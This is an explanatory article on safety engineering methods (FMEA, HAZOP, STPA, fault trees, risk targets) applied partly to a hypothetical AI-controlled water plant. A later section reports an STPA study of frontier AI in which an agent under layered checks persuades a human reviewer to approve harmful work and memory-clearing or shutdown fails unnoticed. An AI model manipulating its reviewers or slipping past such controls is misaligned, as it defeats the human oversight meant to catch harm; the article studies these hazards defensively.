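# Safety engineering for advanced technologies

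## What safety engineering is and the words it uses

Safety engineering is the work of designing, checking and operating a system so that its risk of causing serious harm is acceptably low. Safety engineers work on airliners, nuclear reactors, chemical plants, railway signals and medical devices, and increasingly on products that contain artificial intelligence. They do not aim for zero risk because, according to the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000), nobody can remove every hazardous condition. A safe system therefore always carries some risk, which a person with the authority to do so has examined and accepted.

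Safety engineering is work on a particular system, whether running or still being designed. It differs from theoretical risk research, the study of what catastrophes are possible and what would prevent them in principle, usually before the system exists.

### Where the discipline came from

*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2003), dates most of the rigorous methods to the years after the Second World War, though people worried about dangerous machines long before then. The nuclear power and civil aviation industries had to convince a sceptical public. Chemical companies were running larger plants with more lethal substances, and the US military was building ballistic missiles. Each industry developed its own approach because each had a different problem.

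Aviation engineers learned about safety largely from accidents. When something broke in flight, they fixed the cause and the aircraft flew again. This method, known as "fly-fix-fly", works well where designs change slowly and a single accident is bearable. But the US Air Force still lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and 8,547 people died in them. The Air Force blamed most of these accidents on pilots, though some engineers had doubted that sort of explanation for years. In 1946, William Stieglitz argued that manufacturers must build safety into an aeroplane just as they build in performance and structural strength.

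Missile accidents settled the argument because there were no pilots to blame. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of the fleet entering service. In one accident, the crew was lowering a fuelled missile after an exercise when the lift's drive mechanism failed in the last five feet and the missile fell. The designers had planned the lift's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, and nobody had considered that the crew would have to lower one. Each designer on these projects was responsible for the reliability of a single component, but many of the problems arose from how the components worked together. Repairs would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the weapon and rushed its successor, Minuteman, into service.

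Nuclear weapons and spacecraft had to be "first-time safe", as O'Reilly puts it in *The History of System Safety*. In 1962 the Air Force published its first specification for system safety, and Minuteman became the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. NASA adopted the approach after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. In 1969 the Department of Defense issued a general standard, MIL-STD-882. Several of the definitions below come from its 2012 edition.

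### Losses, hazards and risk

A *loss* is an outcome that the people affected by a system will not accept. Deaths are losses, and a polluted river or a failed space mission can be as well. The people with a stake in the system decide which losses the engineers must work to prevent. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under bad but possible conditions.

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from losses so that they can focus on what they can control. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, uses the example of a nuclear power plant. For people to die of radiation, the plant must release radioactive material, a town must lie nearby and the wind must blow towards it. Engineers can control the release, but they cannot control the wind and may have no say over the town. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths are the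 loss. Engineers first decide where to draw the boundary of the system, and the most useful boundary includes the parts they have some control over.

A hazard is a state that the system should never enter. Beginners tend to define hazards too broadly or too narrowly. "Aircraft in flight" is too broad because, although flight can end in a crash, an aircraft has to fly to be useful. "Brake failure" is too narrow because it is only one possible cause of the hazard, which is that the vehicle comes too close to an obstacle. An analyst who starts from the brakes may miss the case where the brakes work but the software does not apply them.

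*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), a talk on the definitions in the standard of that name, shows how the US military does this. Severity has four categories, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophic harm is a death, permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of more than ten million dollars. Probability runs from frequent down to improbable, with a further level for hazards that the designers have eliminated. A table gives a rating for each pair of severity and probability. A fatal accident that is improbable for any one item is rated "medium", and so is an accident that is likely to happen at some time in the item's life and would keep a worker off work for a few days. A single word or number for risk can therefore cover very different accidents.

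A *safeguard* is any design feature or procedure that prevents a hazard or limits its harm, such as a relief valve, a containment building, an alarm or a checklist. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is the *residual risk*, which a named person or body must accept or reject. In American defence programmes, the programme manager may accept low or medium risks. Serious risks go to a more senior executive, and high risks go to the service's top acquisition official.

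The Air Force Safety Agency points out that the users of a system also inherit the risks that nobody identified, so residual risk is always larger than the risk that someone knowingly accepted. The Department of Defense eventually dropped the term "residual risk" from its standard. Rodriguez explains that the old wording called for acceptance at a single point, after which programmes tended to "close" a hazard and stop looking for ways to reduce it further. The current policy requires a decision before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. The term is still useful if it means a risk that somebody keeps under review.

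### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

A component or system *fails* when it does not perform its intended function. *Reliability* is the probability that it does its specified job for a given time or number of tasks, under stated conditions. Both depend on the specification. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

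Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) describes a reliable but unsafe chemical plant, which makes its product without interruption but releases toxic material into the neighbourhood. A railway signal that turns red whenever its electronics develop a fault can be unreliable but safe. If the electronics are poor, trains run late, but the faults do not cause collisions. Engineers call such a design *fail-safe*. It works only if the system has a safe state to fall back on. Operators can shut down a reactor, but a crew cannot simply switch off an airliner in flight.

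Accidents can also happen when every part works as specified. The accepted explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is an example. The spacecraft descended on engines that its software had to cut when sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced a brief false signal, which was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated this signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Because the sensors and the software both met their specifications, making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

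Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, the pressure is higher and the burst causes more damage. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

The distinction between safety and reliability seems right for whole systems, but it is easy to take too far. A relief valve that sticks is both a reliability problem and a safety problem, and a safeguard that works only half the time is a poor one. Civil aviation and nuclear power have relied heavily on reliable components, and Leveson grants that the aviation approach succeeded, partly because commercial aircraft change so little from one generation to the next. Reliability figures leave out problems in how parts interact, which matter most in new and complicated designs. Leveson (2013) explains in *An Introduction to System Safety* that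 an engineer can establish how reliable a valve is by studying the valve, but can judge whether it is safe only by looking at the spacecraft around it.

### Wear, design errors and attackers

The distinction between random hardware failures and systematic failures is important when calculating a failure rate. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the definitions from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software. A *random hardware failure* results from physical degradation. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of relays is fairly predictable. A *systematic failure* has a definite cause, such as a mistake in the requirements, design or program. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate it. Electropedia's *systematic failure*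 (2014), an entry in the official vocabulary of electrical engineering, repeats this condition word for word.

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* lists software faults as systematic because software does not wear out. A worn-out pump can be replaced with a new one of the same model, but replacing a controller that has a programming error doesn't help, because every copy of that model has the same error and the same conditions will trigger it in all of them. According to the standard, engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but have no comparable way to estimate the rate of systematic failures.

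In ordinary usage, *safety* concerns accidents and *security* concerns people who mean harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary differs slightly: security covers intentional acts, while safety covers harmful consequences whatever their cause. The agency adds that no exact distinction exists. Measures for one can help or hinder the other. A locked door, for example, keeps intruders out but may slow an evacuation. The main difference for engineers is that an attacker can choose the weakest point and the worst moment. A failure rate from years of accident records therefore gives little idea of how often an attack would succeed.

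### From first sketch to scrapyard

Safety work covers a system's whole life. Engineers first set the system's boundary and name the losses they want to prevent. They look for hazards that could lead to those losses and set targets, such as a highest tolerable rate for each hazard. They then design the system to meet the targets and use testing and analysis to check whether it does. In many industries they must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Once the system is running, its operators watch for incidents and reassess the risk whenever the equipment or its surroundings change. At the end of its life, the system must be dismantled safely. Engineers go back and forth between these steps, but the early ones matter most. Leveson cites an estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions that affect safety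 are made before detailed design. If engineers find a hazard later, they usually have to contain it with added equipment, which costs more and works less well than designing it out.

### What is different about trained AI

Programmers write conventional software line by line, and a reviewer can compare each line with a requirement, although the requirement may be incomplete, as it was for the Mars Polar Lander. Developers of a trained AI system instead choose a general mathematical structure with many adjustable values, often billions, and supply examples or practice tasks. An algorithm then adjusts the values until the outputs score well. The finished product consists mostly of these values, so a reviewer will find no line that corresponds to a rule such as "never exceed this dose". The developers also have no complete specification of what the system will do with an input unlike any they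 have tried.

This makes the terms above harder to apply. Failure means falling short of a requirement, and *Engineering a Safer World* concludes that nothing can fail where nobody has stated or assumed a requirement. An AI system loosely instructed to keep quality high and costs low could do something dangerous without breaking any written rule. There may then be no clear answer to whether it has "failed", but it is usually clear whether it has put the plant into a hazardous state. That is a good reason to begin with hazards when the component is a trained one.

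A trained system's errors are systematic. Copies of a model share the same learned values, so a second copy does not protect against a mistake in the first. Many models also choose their outputs partly at random, so the same input may produce an error one day and not the next. Such errors can look like the effects of wear, but an error rate measured on one set of inputs holds only while the inputs stay similar. The errors are also harder to correct, because retraining may change unrelated behaviour. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on US defence purchasing, developers must still assess the hazards of artificial intelligence and autonomy within the same system safety process as any others.

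### An invented water plant

In a hypothetical water-treatment plant, an AI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions) sets the dose of a treatment chemical every minute. The plant has two safeguards against a wrong dose. A limiter can stop the dosing pump, and a human operator can stop the whole plant. The agent, the limiter and the operator all read the same sensor. The loss to prevent is harm to people from overdosed water.

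## Finding what can go wrong before it happens

A hazard analysis is an orderly search for the ways in which a system could cause harm. Engineers work from drawings and written descriptions, ideally before anyone builds the system. According to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), more than a hundred safety analysis techniques exist, but analysts use only a few regularly. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts of a system, HAZOP from what flows through it, and STPA from the commands that people and machines give.

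### Part by part: FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) grew out of American military work on reliability in the 1940s and 1950s. The analyst lists the system's parts and asks how each one could fail. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and each of these is a *failure mode*. The analyst works forwards from each failure mode to its effect on neighbouring parts and the whole system, and notes what might cause it and how anyone would notice.

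Many teams also give each failure mode three scores, often from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the fault is likely to arise, and detection is how likely the fault is to go unnoticed, so a high detection score is bad. The product of the three is the *risk priority number*, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. One row of a worksheet for the water plant might look like this, with invented scores:

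| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical sensor | Reads too low | Deposits on the probe | Agent raises the dose and overdosed water reaches customers | 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 |

The detection score is low because the analyst expects either the plant's limiter or its operator to detect an overdose.

Teams can analyse a procedure in the same way. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes how hospitals do this for a treatment in which staff make a new radiation plan from a scan taken during the session. A team from several professions maps each step, predicts what could go wrong there and assigns the three scores.

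Critics object to the multiplication because the scores are only ranks. A fault with an occurrence score of 4 is more frequent than one with a score of 2, but it may be a hundred times as frequent rather than twice. Suppose a fault that could kill scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which makes 60. A nuisance with scores of 3, 7 and 4 comes to 84, so a team working down the list would fix the nuisance first. A single guess can also change the product greatly. If the analyst of the water plant notices that the limiter and the operator both rely on the faulty sensor, the detection score should rise from 2 to perhaps 9, which increases the product from 72 to 324.

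In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with a rating of how much a fault needs further action. Hospitals have worried little about how the scores are calculated. Many of the studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* treat the ranking mainly as a rough way to compare faults, which seems right. A different scoring method therefore does little to weaken their analysis.

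FMEA is good at exposing single points of failure, meaning parts whose failure alone can bring the system down. Its main weakness is that the analyst usually assumes that only one thing fails at a time and that every input to the part is normal. Under these assumptions, the analyst will miss two faults that are harmless alone but dangerous together, or an accident like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which nothing broke.

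### Flow by flow: HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for plants where the danger comes from what flows through the pipes. A team of designers, operators and maintenance staff meets with a chairperson and goes through the plant's drawings one section at a time. For each section they state what the designer intended, for instance that a pipe carries two litres of treatment chemical an hour from the tank to the water main. They then combine a short list of guide words with flow, pressure, temperature and anything else that matters in that section.

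For the dosing pipe, "no flow" means untreated water, perhaps because the tank is empty. "More flow" means an overdose, which could result from a wrong setting, a worn valve or a stronger pump fitted during a repair. "Less flow" could come from a partial blockage. "Reverse flow" means water runs back into the chemical tank, which can happen if the pressure in the main exceeds the pressure in the pipe. For each deviation, the team records possible causes, consequences, existing protection and any action needed.

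The guide words prompt people to consider events that nobody would otherwise raise, and reverse flow is the classic example. A deviation can also occur when no part is broken, as when a working pump delivers too much because someone set it too high. But the team examines one section of pipe at a time, so it may miss a problem that arises from how several distant controllers share information, although a good team can apply the guide words to signals as well as liquids.

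### Accidents as failures of control

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is based on STAMP, a theory of accidents that Leveson developed in the early 2000s. Most people explain an accident as a chain of events. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article for the computing association USENIX, Google engineers describe a problem with this approach. An outage might seem to have begun when the servers went down, but it could equally have begun when someone changed a limit, when a programmer wrote the bug or when a team first automated the task. The choice of a first event is arbitrary, and engineers who choose one tend to fix that link and leave the rest alone.

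Leveson instead asks why the system's *controller* did not keep it out of a hazardous state. A controller may be a person, a program, an AI model or a whole organisation. Leveson's theory borrows four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and a model of its current state. A thermostat has all four in a simple form. Its model is the last temperature it measured, so if someone puts a lamp beside it, it will let the house go cold even though none of its parts has failed.

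This theory covers broken parts, since they can defeat control, but also many other causes of loss. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists software behaviour, human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes that analysts can find with STPA. The theory also gives engineers more time to act, because a system can remain in a hazardous state for weeks before conditions become bad enough for a loss, and somebody can notice and fix the problem in that time.

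### STPA on the water plant

In the first of STPA's four steps, the analyst names the losses and hazards. For the water plant, the loss is harm to people from overdosed water, and the hazard is that water leaving the plant contains more of the chemical than people can safely drink. The design must therefore enforce the constraint that the concentration stays below the safe limit. A full analysis would add undertreated water as a second hazard, because a limiter that prevents overdosing can also harm people if it stops the pump unnecessarily.

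The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, called the *control structure*. Arrows pointing down stand for commands and arrows pointing up for feedback. The agent commands the pump's dose, the limiter can stop the pump, and the operator can stop the plant. All three get their feedback from one sensor. A drawing of the pipes would show where that sensor sits, but not that all three controllers depend on it.

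In the third step, the analyst asks when each command would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the controller does not give a command that the situation requires, gives one that is wrong for the situation, gives one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies one for too long or too short a time.

| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
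| Agent sets the dose | Does not lower the dose when the concentration is too high | Raises the dose when the water already holds enough | Lowers the dose after overdosed water has left | Holds a high dose after the need for it has passed |
| Limiter stops the pump | Does not stop the pump during an overdose | Stops the pump when the dose is right (undertreated water) | Stops the pump too late | Lets the pump restart while the concentration is still high |
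| Operator stops the plant | Does not stop the plant during an overdose | Stops the plant when the water is safe (loss of supply) | Stops the plant too late | Restarts the plant before flushing the pipes |

The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe command might happen. For example, the agent might raise the dose when the water already contains enough. The analyst asks whether the agent could decide wrongly on correct information, whether its information could be wrong, whether its command could fail to reach the pump, and whether the pump could do something other than what the agent commanded.

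The plant's worst scenario starts with wrong information. Deposits build up on the sensor, and it reads too low. The agent receives a figure below its target and raises the dose, as it should. The real concentration climbs but the reading hardly moves, so a minute later the agent raises the dose again. The analyst then asks why the limiter would not stop the pump, and finds that the limiter compares the same low reading with its threshold. The operator's screen also shows an ordinary figure, which is more convincing because the limiter has not stopped the pump. People are drinking overdosed water even though the agent, the limiter and the operator have all done their jobs correctly.

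The analysis leads to requirements such as a separate measurement for the limiter and an alarm that compares the reading with the amount of chemical the pump has used. A better agent or a more reliable limiter would not have helped.

The FMEA worksheet listed the same fault, and a careful analyst could have reached the same conclusion from it. But in an FMEA, the analyst can easily assume the limiter will catch the fault, enter a 2 for detection and go on to the next row. STPA treats the limiter as another controller, so the analyst has to ask what information the limiter uses and where that information comes from.

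The analyst can also find scenarios in which no part has failed. If dosed water takes ten minutes to reach the sensor and the agent adjusts the dose every minute, the agent may make nine more increases before the first one shows up in the reading. A supplier may deliver a stronger solution than usual, so that the normal pump setting gives too high a dose. The agent may also respond badly to a correct reading because its training included no floodwater. Reviewers have no written rule for the agent's decisions that they could check, so the analyst can only pass this last scenario on to the people who test the agent.

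### Google's experience

An accident much like the water plant's happened at Google in 2021. The company runs software that monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and reduces the allowance of any service that consistently uses less. According to the USENIX article, this software received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a new allowance well below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a message that it was pending. The cut took effect and a major outage followed. Engineers had put a lot of care into how the software calculated allowances, but much less into the usage figures it relied on.

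Google had begun using STPA the year before. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports the results of Google's pilot study, citing a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas. Two engineers working part-time for five months found faults that, if corrected beforehand, would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for such a small effort, but the incidents were assessed in hindsight, and no similar team tried an older method for comparison. Thomas is also a co-author of the STPA handbook.

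*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) shows the method applied at the design stage, to a planned system for marking closed roads on Google Maps. An outside supplier periodically sends a complete list of closures. The software compares each new list with the previous one and sends only the differences to the map. Suppose a closure of 25th Street first appears on the second list, but the update is lost on its way to the map. The third list also includes the street, so the software finds no difference and never resends the update, and drivers continue to see the road as open.

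The engineers found this flaw in the design document after 26 hours of work, and they estimate that fixing it later would have taken months. The remedy was to give the software feedback from the map, so that it compares the supplier's list with what drivers see. Klein and colleagues stress that every component worked as designed. That is a little generous, since something has to lose the first update, but large computer systems routinely lose updates and a sound design recovers from them.

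STPA has been harder to spread than to use. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus reports that newcomers struggled to draw a useful control structure in a two-day course, mainly because they could not find the right level of detail. When Google offered a three-day workshop on the whole method, places filled within days, but only about half of those who registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not then try STPA on their own systems.

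### Comparisons with older methods

To find out whether STPA is better than the alternatives, people must apply different methods to the same system, because a company's success stories cannot show this. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran such a comparison with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, whom they split at random into three groups of seven. Each group used FMEA, STPA and fault trees (diagrams that work back from an unwanted event to its causes), applying each method to a different system. The systems were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had about two hours of training in each method and up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

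| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA was the most thorough method and the slowest, though by their figures the students using it still found slightly more requirements per hour than those using FMEA. The comparison rests on only nine results, from three groups and three systems. The percentages are shares of the requirements that the students found by any method, so a requirement that everyone missed does not lower any method's score. A trivial requirement also counts as much as one that would prevent a crash.

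Leveson and Thomas, by contrast, report that STPA took less time than the older methods. Both findings could be true. A two-hour analysis of a train door favours a method that beginners can learn quickly, while an FMEA of a large aircraft system can run to thousands of rows.

Sulaman and colleagues compared an FMEA with an STPA of the same forward collision avoidance system for cars and found that the two methods gave similar results. However, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, in which analysts ask what happens if each function of the system is lost or goes wrong.

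The most ambitious evaluation is *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). About 20 specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the European and Brazilian regulators, the United Nations aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that had already passed the standard assessment. They found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked, and learned only afterwards which safety problems had come to light in service. More than two thirds of those who answered each survey question agreed on the answer.

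Hiding the known problems until the end was a good design because it made it harder for people to "predict" what they already knew. But the main results are survey answers, not counts of flaws found and missed. A new team might have found something with any method, and no second team repeated the standard process for comparison. Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes more reliably than current practice, but they answered years after investigators had explained the crashes.

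Advocates of STPA have produced much of the favourable evidence. Thomas helped to write the handbook and led the aviation study. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (Fleming, Thomas and Leveson, 2015) found shortcomings in the standard aviation process, and all three had worked on STPA. Developers usually know a new method best, so their involvement does not make the findings wrong, but outside results deserve extra weight. Those results are mixed. Teikari, who reviewed four methods for nuclear control systems at the Finnish research centre VTT, notes that in some systems STPA has exposed faults that analysts using the traditional methods had missed.

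Together, the studies give fairly good reason to add STPA wherever software and people share control, but little reason to drop the older methods. The radiotherapy review notes that FMEA and STPA can lead analysts to different causes and remedies. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) presents aviation industry guidance that takes a similar view, under which manufacturers keep their existing process and use STPA to support it.

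### Applying STPA to AI systems

An AI model fits easily into a control structure because it receives information and gives commands. The analyst can therefore ask the same four questions about it as about a pilot. Mylius credits Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) with case studies of this kind on narrow AI systems, which do one sort of task. Their *From Silos to Systems* traces unsafe commands to the scenarios that could lead to losses.

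Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic procedure. Mylius analysed a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent that works inside a company under several layers of checks. Mylius started with six losses and 18 hazards, then concentrated on one of each, listed the unsafe commands and worked out detailed scenarios for four of them.

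Several of the causes had little to do with the model. Staff who should shut the system down might delay because the company wants to finish its work, and they might lack the authority to overrule managers. A command to clear the agent's memory might fail, and nobody would know because the design included no check that it had worked. A human reviewer might approve harmful work because the agent had been persuasive, and the designers had assumed that reviewers could not be persuaded. This last failure requires both a person who can be persuaded and a channel through which the agent can reach that person, so an analyst who studied the model and the staff separately could easily miss it.

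Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. The exercise also took place on paper, without details of a real system from a developer, and no second analyst tried another method on the same material. Mylius recommends a trial in which one or two people inside a company analyse a single threat, record the cost and compare their findings with the company's existing list.

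Mylius's analysis is also limited because it took its list of hazards from an earlier study of threats. STPA helps an analyst work out how a known hazard could arise, but it gives less help with hazards that nobody has thought of, and these may matter most for a new kind of general-purpose model. The analyst also treats the model as a single component, so the analysis often can't explain why a trained model might give an unsafe command. Engineers must then design the rest of the system on the assumption that it might.

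### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA's structure makes it laborious but also suitable for automation. An analyst must fill in four boxes for every command and ask a fixed set of questions about every box. A language model can draft the answers in minutes. Mylius argues that developers could divide the work into small, traceable tasks and leave the experts to check the results. In *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, Okamura, Lavesson and Gorschek design a series of AI processing steps to support STPA for aircraft.

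Researchers have been cautious about relying on such help. Graydon and Lehman (2025), whom Mylius cites, examined proposals to use language models for writing safety arguments, a related task, and concluded that engineers should treat this use as experimental until further research shows that it works. Mylius expected newer models to become considerably more reliable, and models have advanced quickly since then. But checking a model's work remains the main difficulty, even when the model is more fluent. An expert can reject a far-fetched scenario in a few seconds but may not notice that a scenario is missing, especially when a long, tidy table makes the analysis look complete.

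A fair trial would therefore measure what the model misses. One way to do this, suggested by the aviation study, is to give the model a system whose later problems the organisers know and count how many it anticipates. The organisers would have to choose unpublished problems, since a language model may have learned about a famous accident from the investigators' report. They should also be wary of using a model to analyse a system that contains a copy of that model, because the two would probably overlook the same things.

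### What a finished analysis leaves out

Neither STPA nor any other method can produce what Klein and colleagues describe as STPA's output, a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". NASA's *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024) points out that every hazard analysis covers a chosen scope at a chosen level of detail, with a chosen set of prompts. The four kinds of unsafe command cover the possibilities well for any command in the diagram, but they do not help with a command the analyst left out. For example, the diagram of the water plant omits the technician who calibrates the sensor. If the technician uses the wrong reference solution, the sensor will read low from the day it is serviced, and an analyst who follows the diagram faithfully will miss the error.

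The quality of the result therefore depends heavily on the people doing the analysis. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that had applied STPA to an important information system for several years. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project was not producing what its sponsors expected. To help decide whether it should continue, change course or pause, the auditors checked the work against SAE J3307, a 2025 standard that sets out the tasks and outputs of a proper STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt advise every team to include an expert facilitator, a role that usually takes years of experience on large projects. Mylius is more optimistic and thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough for a pilot in a few weeks. Google's difficulties with training suggest that at least the first few analyses need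 an expert present.

STPA also gives no probabilities. Mylius defends this for frontier AI, where there are few records to calculate from and an invented figure could mislead. But the engineers still have to decide what to fix first. Klein and colleagues plot each possible remedy by its effort and likely impact, which is sensible but relies on judgement. In the water plant, the analysis lists the fouled sensor and the stronger delivery of chemical without ranking them, and the owners cannot learn from it whether the sensor is likely to foul every few months or once in fifty years.

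## Calculating how often a system will fail

To decide how much to spend on reducing each hazard, a plant's owners need to know roughly how often it will lead to harm and what rate is acceptable. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry express both as numbers. Their methods are easy to follow, but their estimates have a mixed record.

### Setting a target

Aviation has the best-known target. A *catastrophic* failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and its average probability must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure came from rough reasoning. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces it to the British regulators who certified Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that hazards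 in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million flight hours in total. Checking every hazard against that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of one per billion flight hours.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, will fly 90 million hours. If a particular catastrophic failure occurs at the limit of one in a billion per hour, the chance that it ever happens in that fleet is about 9 per cent. The limits are looser for less severe failures. They are about one in ten million per hour for a failure that might kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for a failure that might injure passengers or greatly increase the crew's workload.

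The FAA requires more than a calculated probability of failure. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates it to be. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the manufacturer also cannot rely on a calculation that puts its probability below one in a billion. These rules seem wise, because no practical programme of test flights could confirm such a low rate.

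IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics and software, starts from the risk without the safeguard. Engineers estimate how often the harm would occur if the safeguard did not exist and decide what rate is tolerable. The first figure divided by the second is the *risk reduction* that the safeguard must provide. The standard sorts safeguards into four *safety integrity levels*:

| Level | Risk reduction | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if the safeguard works continuously |
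|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

In its overview of the standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives the example of an accident that would kill one person about every ten years. A safeguard that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would make that about once in 800 years, and a reduction of this size requires level 1. The level applies to a complete function, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, so it covers the sensor, the electronics and the valve together.

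The levels also come with requirements for how people specify, design and modify the system, because a hardware failure rate doesn't include design mistakes. IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was in the specification in 44 per cent of them, and in design, installation or commissioning in another 21 per cent.

British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", even if they have already met a target. Safety engineers call this ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". According to the courts, as quoted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. So a measure that costs slightly more than it seems to be worth is still compulsory.

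HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major chemical accidents could happen, divides risks into three regions. The owner must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. In the middle region, the owner has to show that further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. For a broadly acceptable risk, it may be enough to follow up-to-date standards and good practice. HSE usually counts a risk as intolerable above a one in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable.

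### Fault trees and event trees

To compare a design with a target, engineers need to estimate the rate of an accident that may never have happened. They break the accident into smaller events that they have records of, such as a relay sticking, and combine the figures.

A *fault tree* starts from the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. In the water plant, the top event is overdosed water reaching customers. This requires the agent to give a dangerous command, the limiter to fail and the operator to miss the problem, so the analyst joins the three with an AND gate. The limiter fails if either its relay sticks or its electronics go wrong, so the analyst joins these two with an OR gate.

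If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts the small chance that both events happen. For example, if the relay sticks 6 times in 1,000, the electronics fail 4 times in 1,000, and either fault disables the limiter, then the limiter fails about 10 times in 1,000.

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has two. Both include the dangerous command and the operator's mistake, and the third failure is the relay in one set and the electronics in the other. The set with the relay accounts for 60 per cent of the total, so improving the limiter's relay would help more than improving its electronics. A cut set with only one member is a single point of failure, which the FAA forbids where the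 result would be catastrophic. Large systems can have a huge number of cut sets, and analysts usually drop those below some probability threshold.

An *event tree* runs forwards from an initial event and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Suppose the agent gives a dangerous command once a decade on average, the limiter fails 1 time in 100, and the operator misses the problem 1 time in 10.

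| Limiter | Operator | Outcome | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the pump | Not needed | No overdose | 0.099 |
| Fails | Stops the plant | Loss of supply, nobody harmed | 0.0009 |
| Fails | Misses the problem | Overdosed water reaches customers | 0.0001 |

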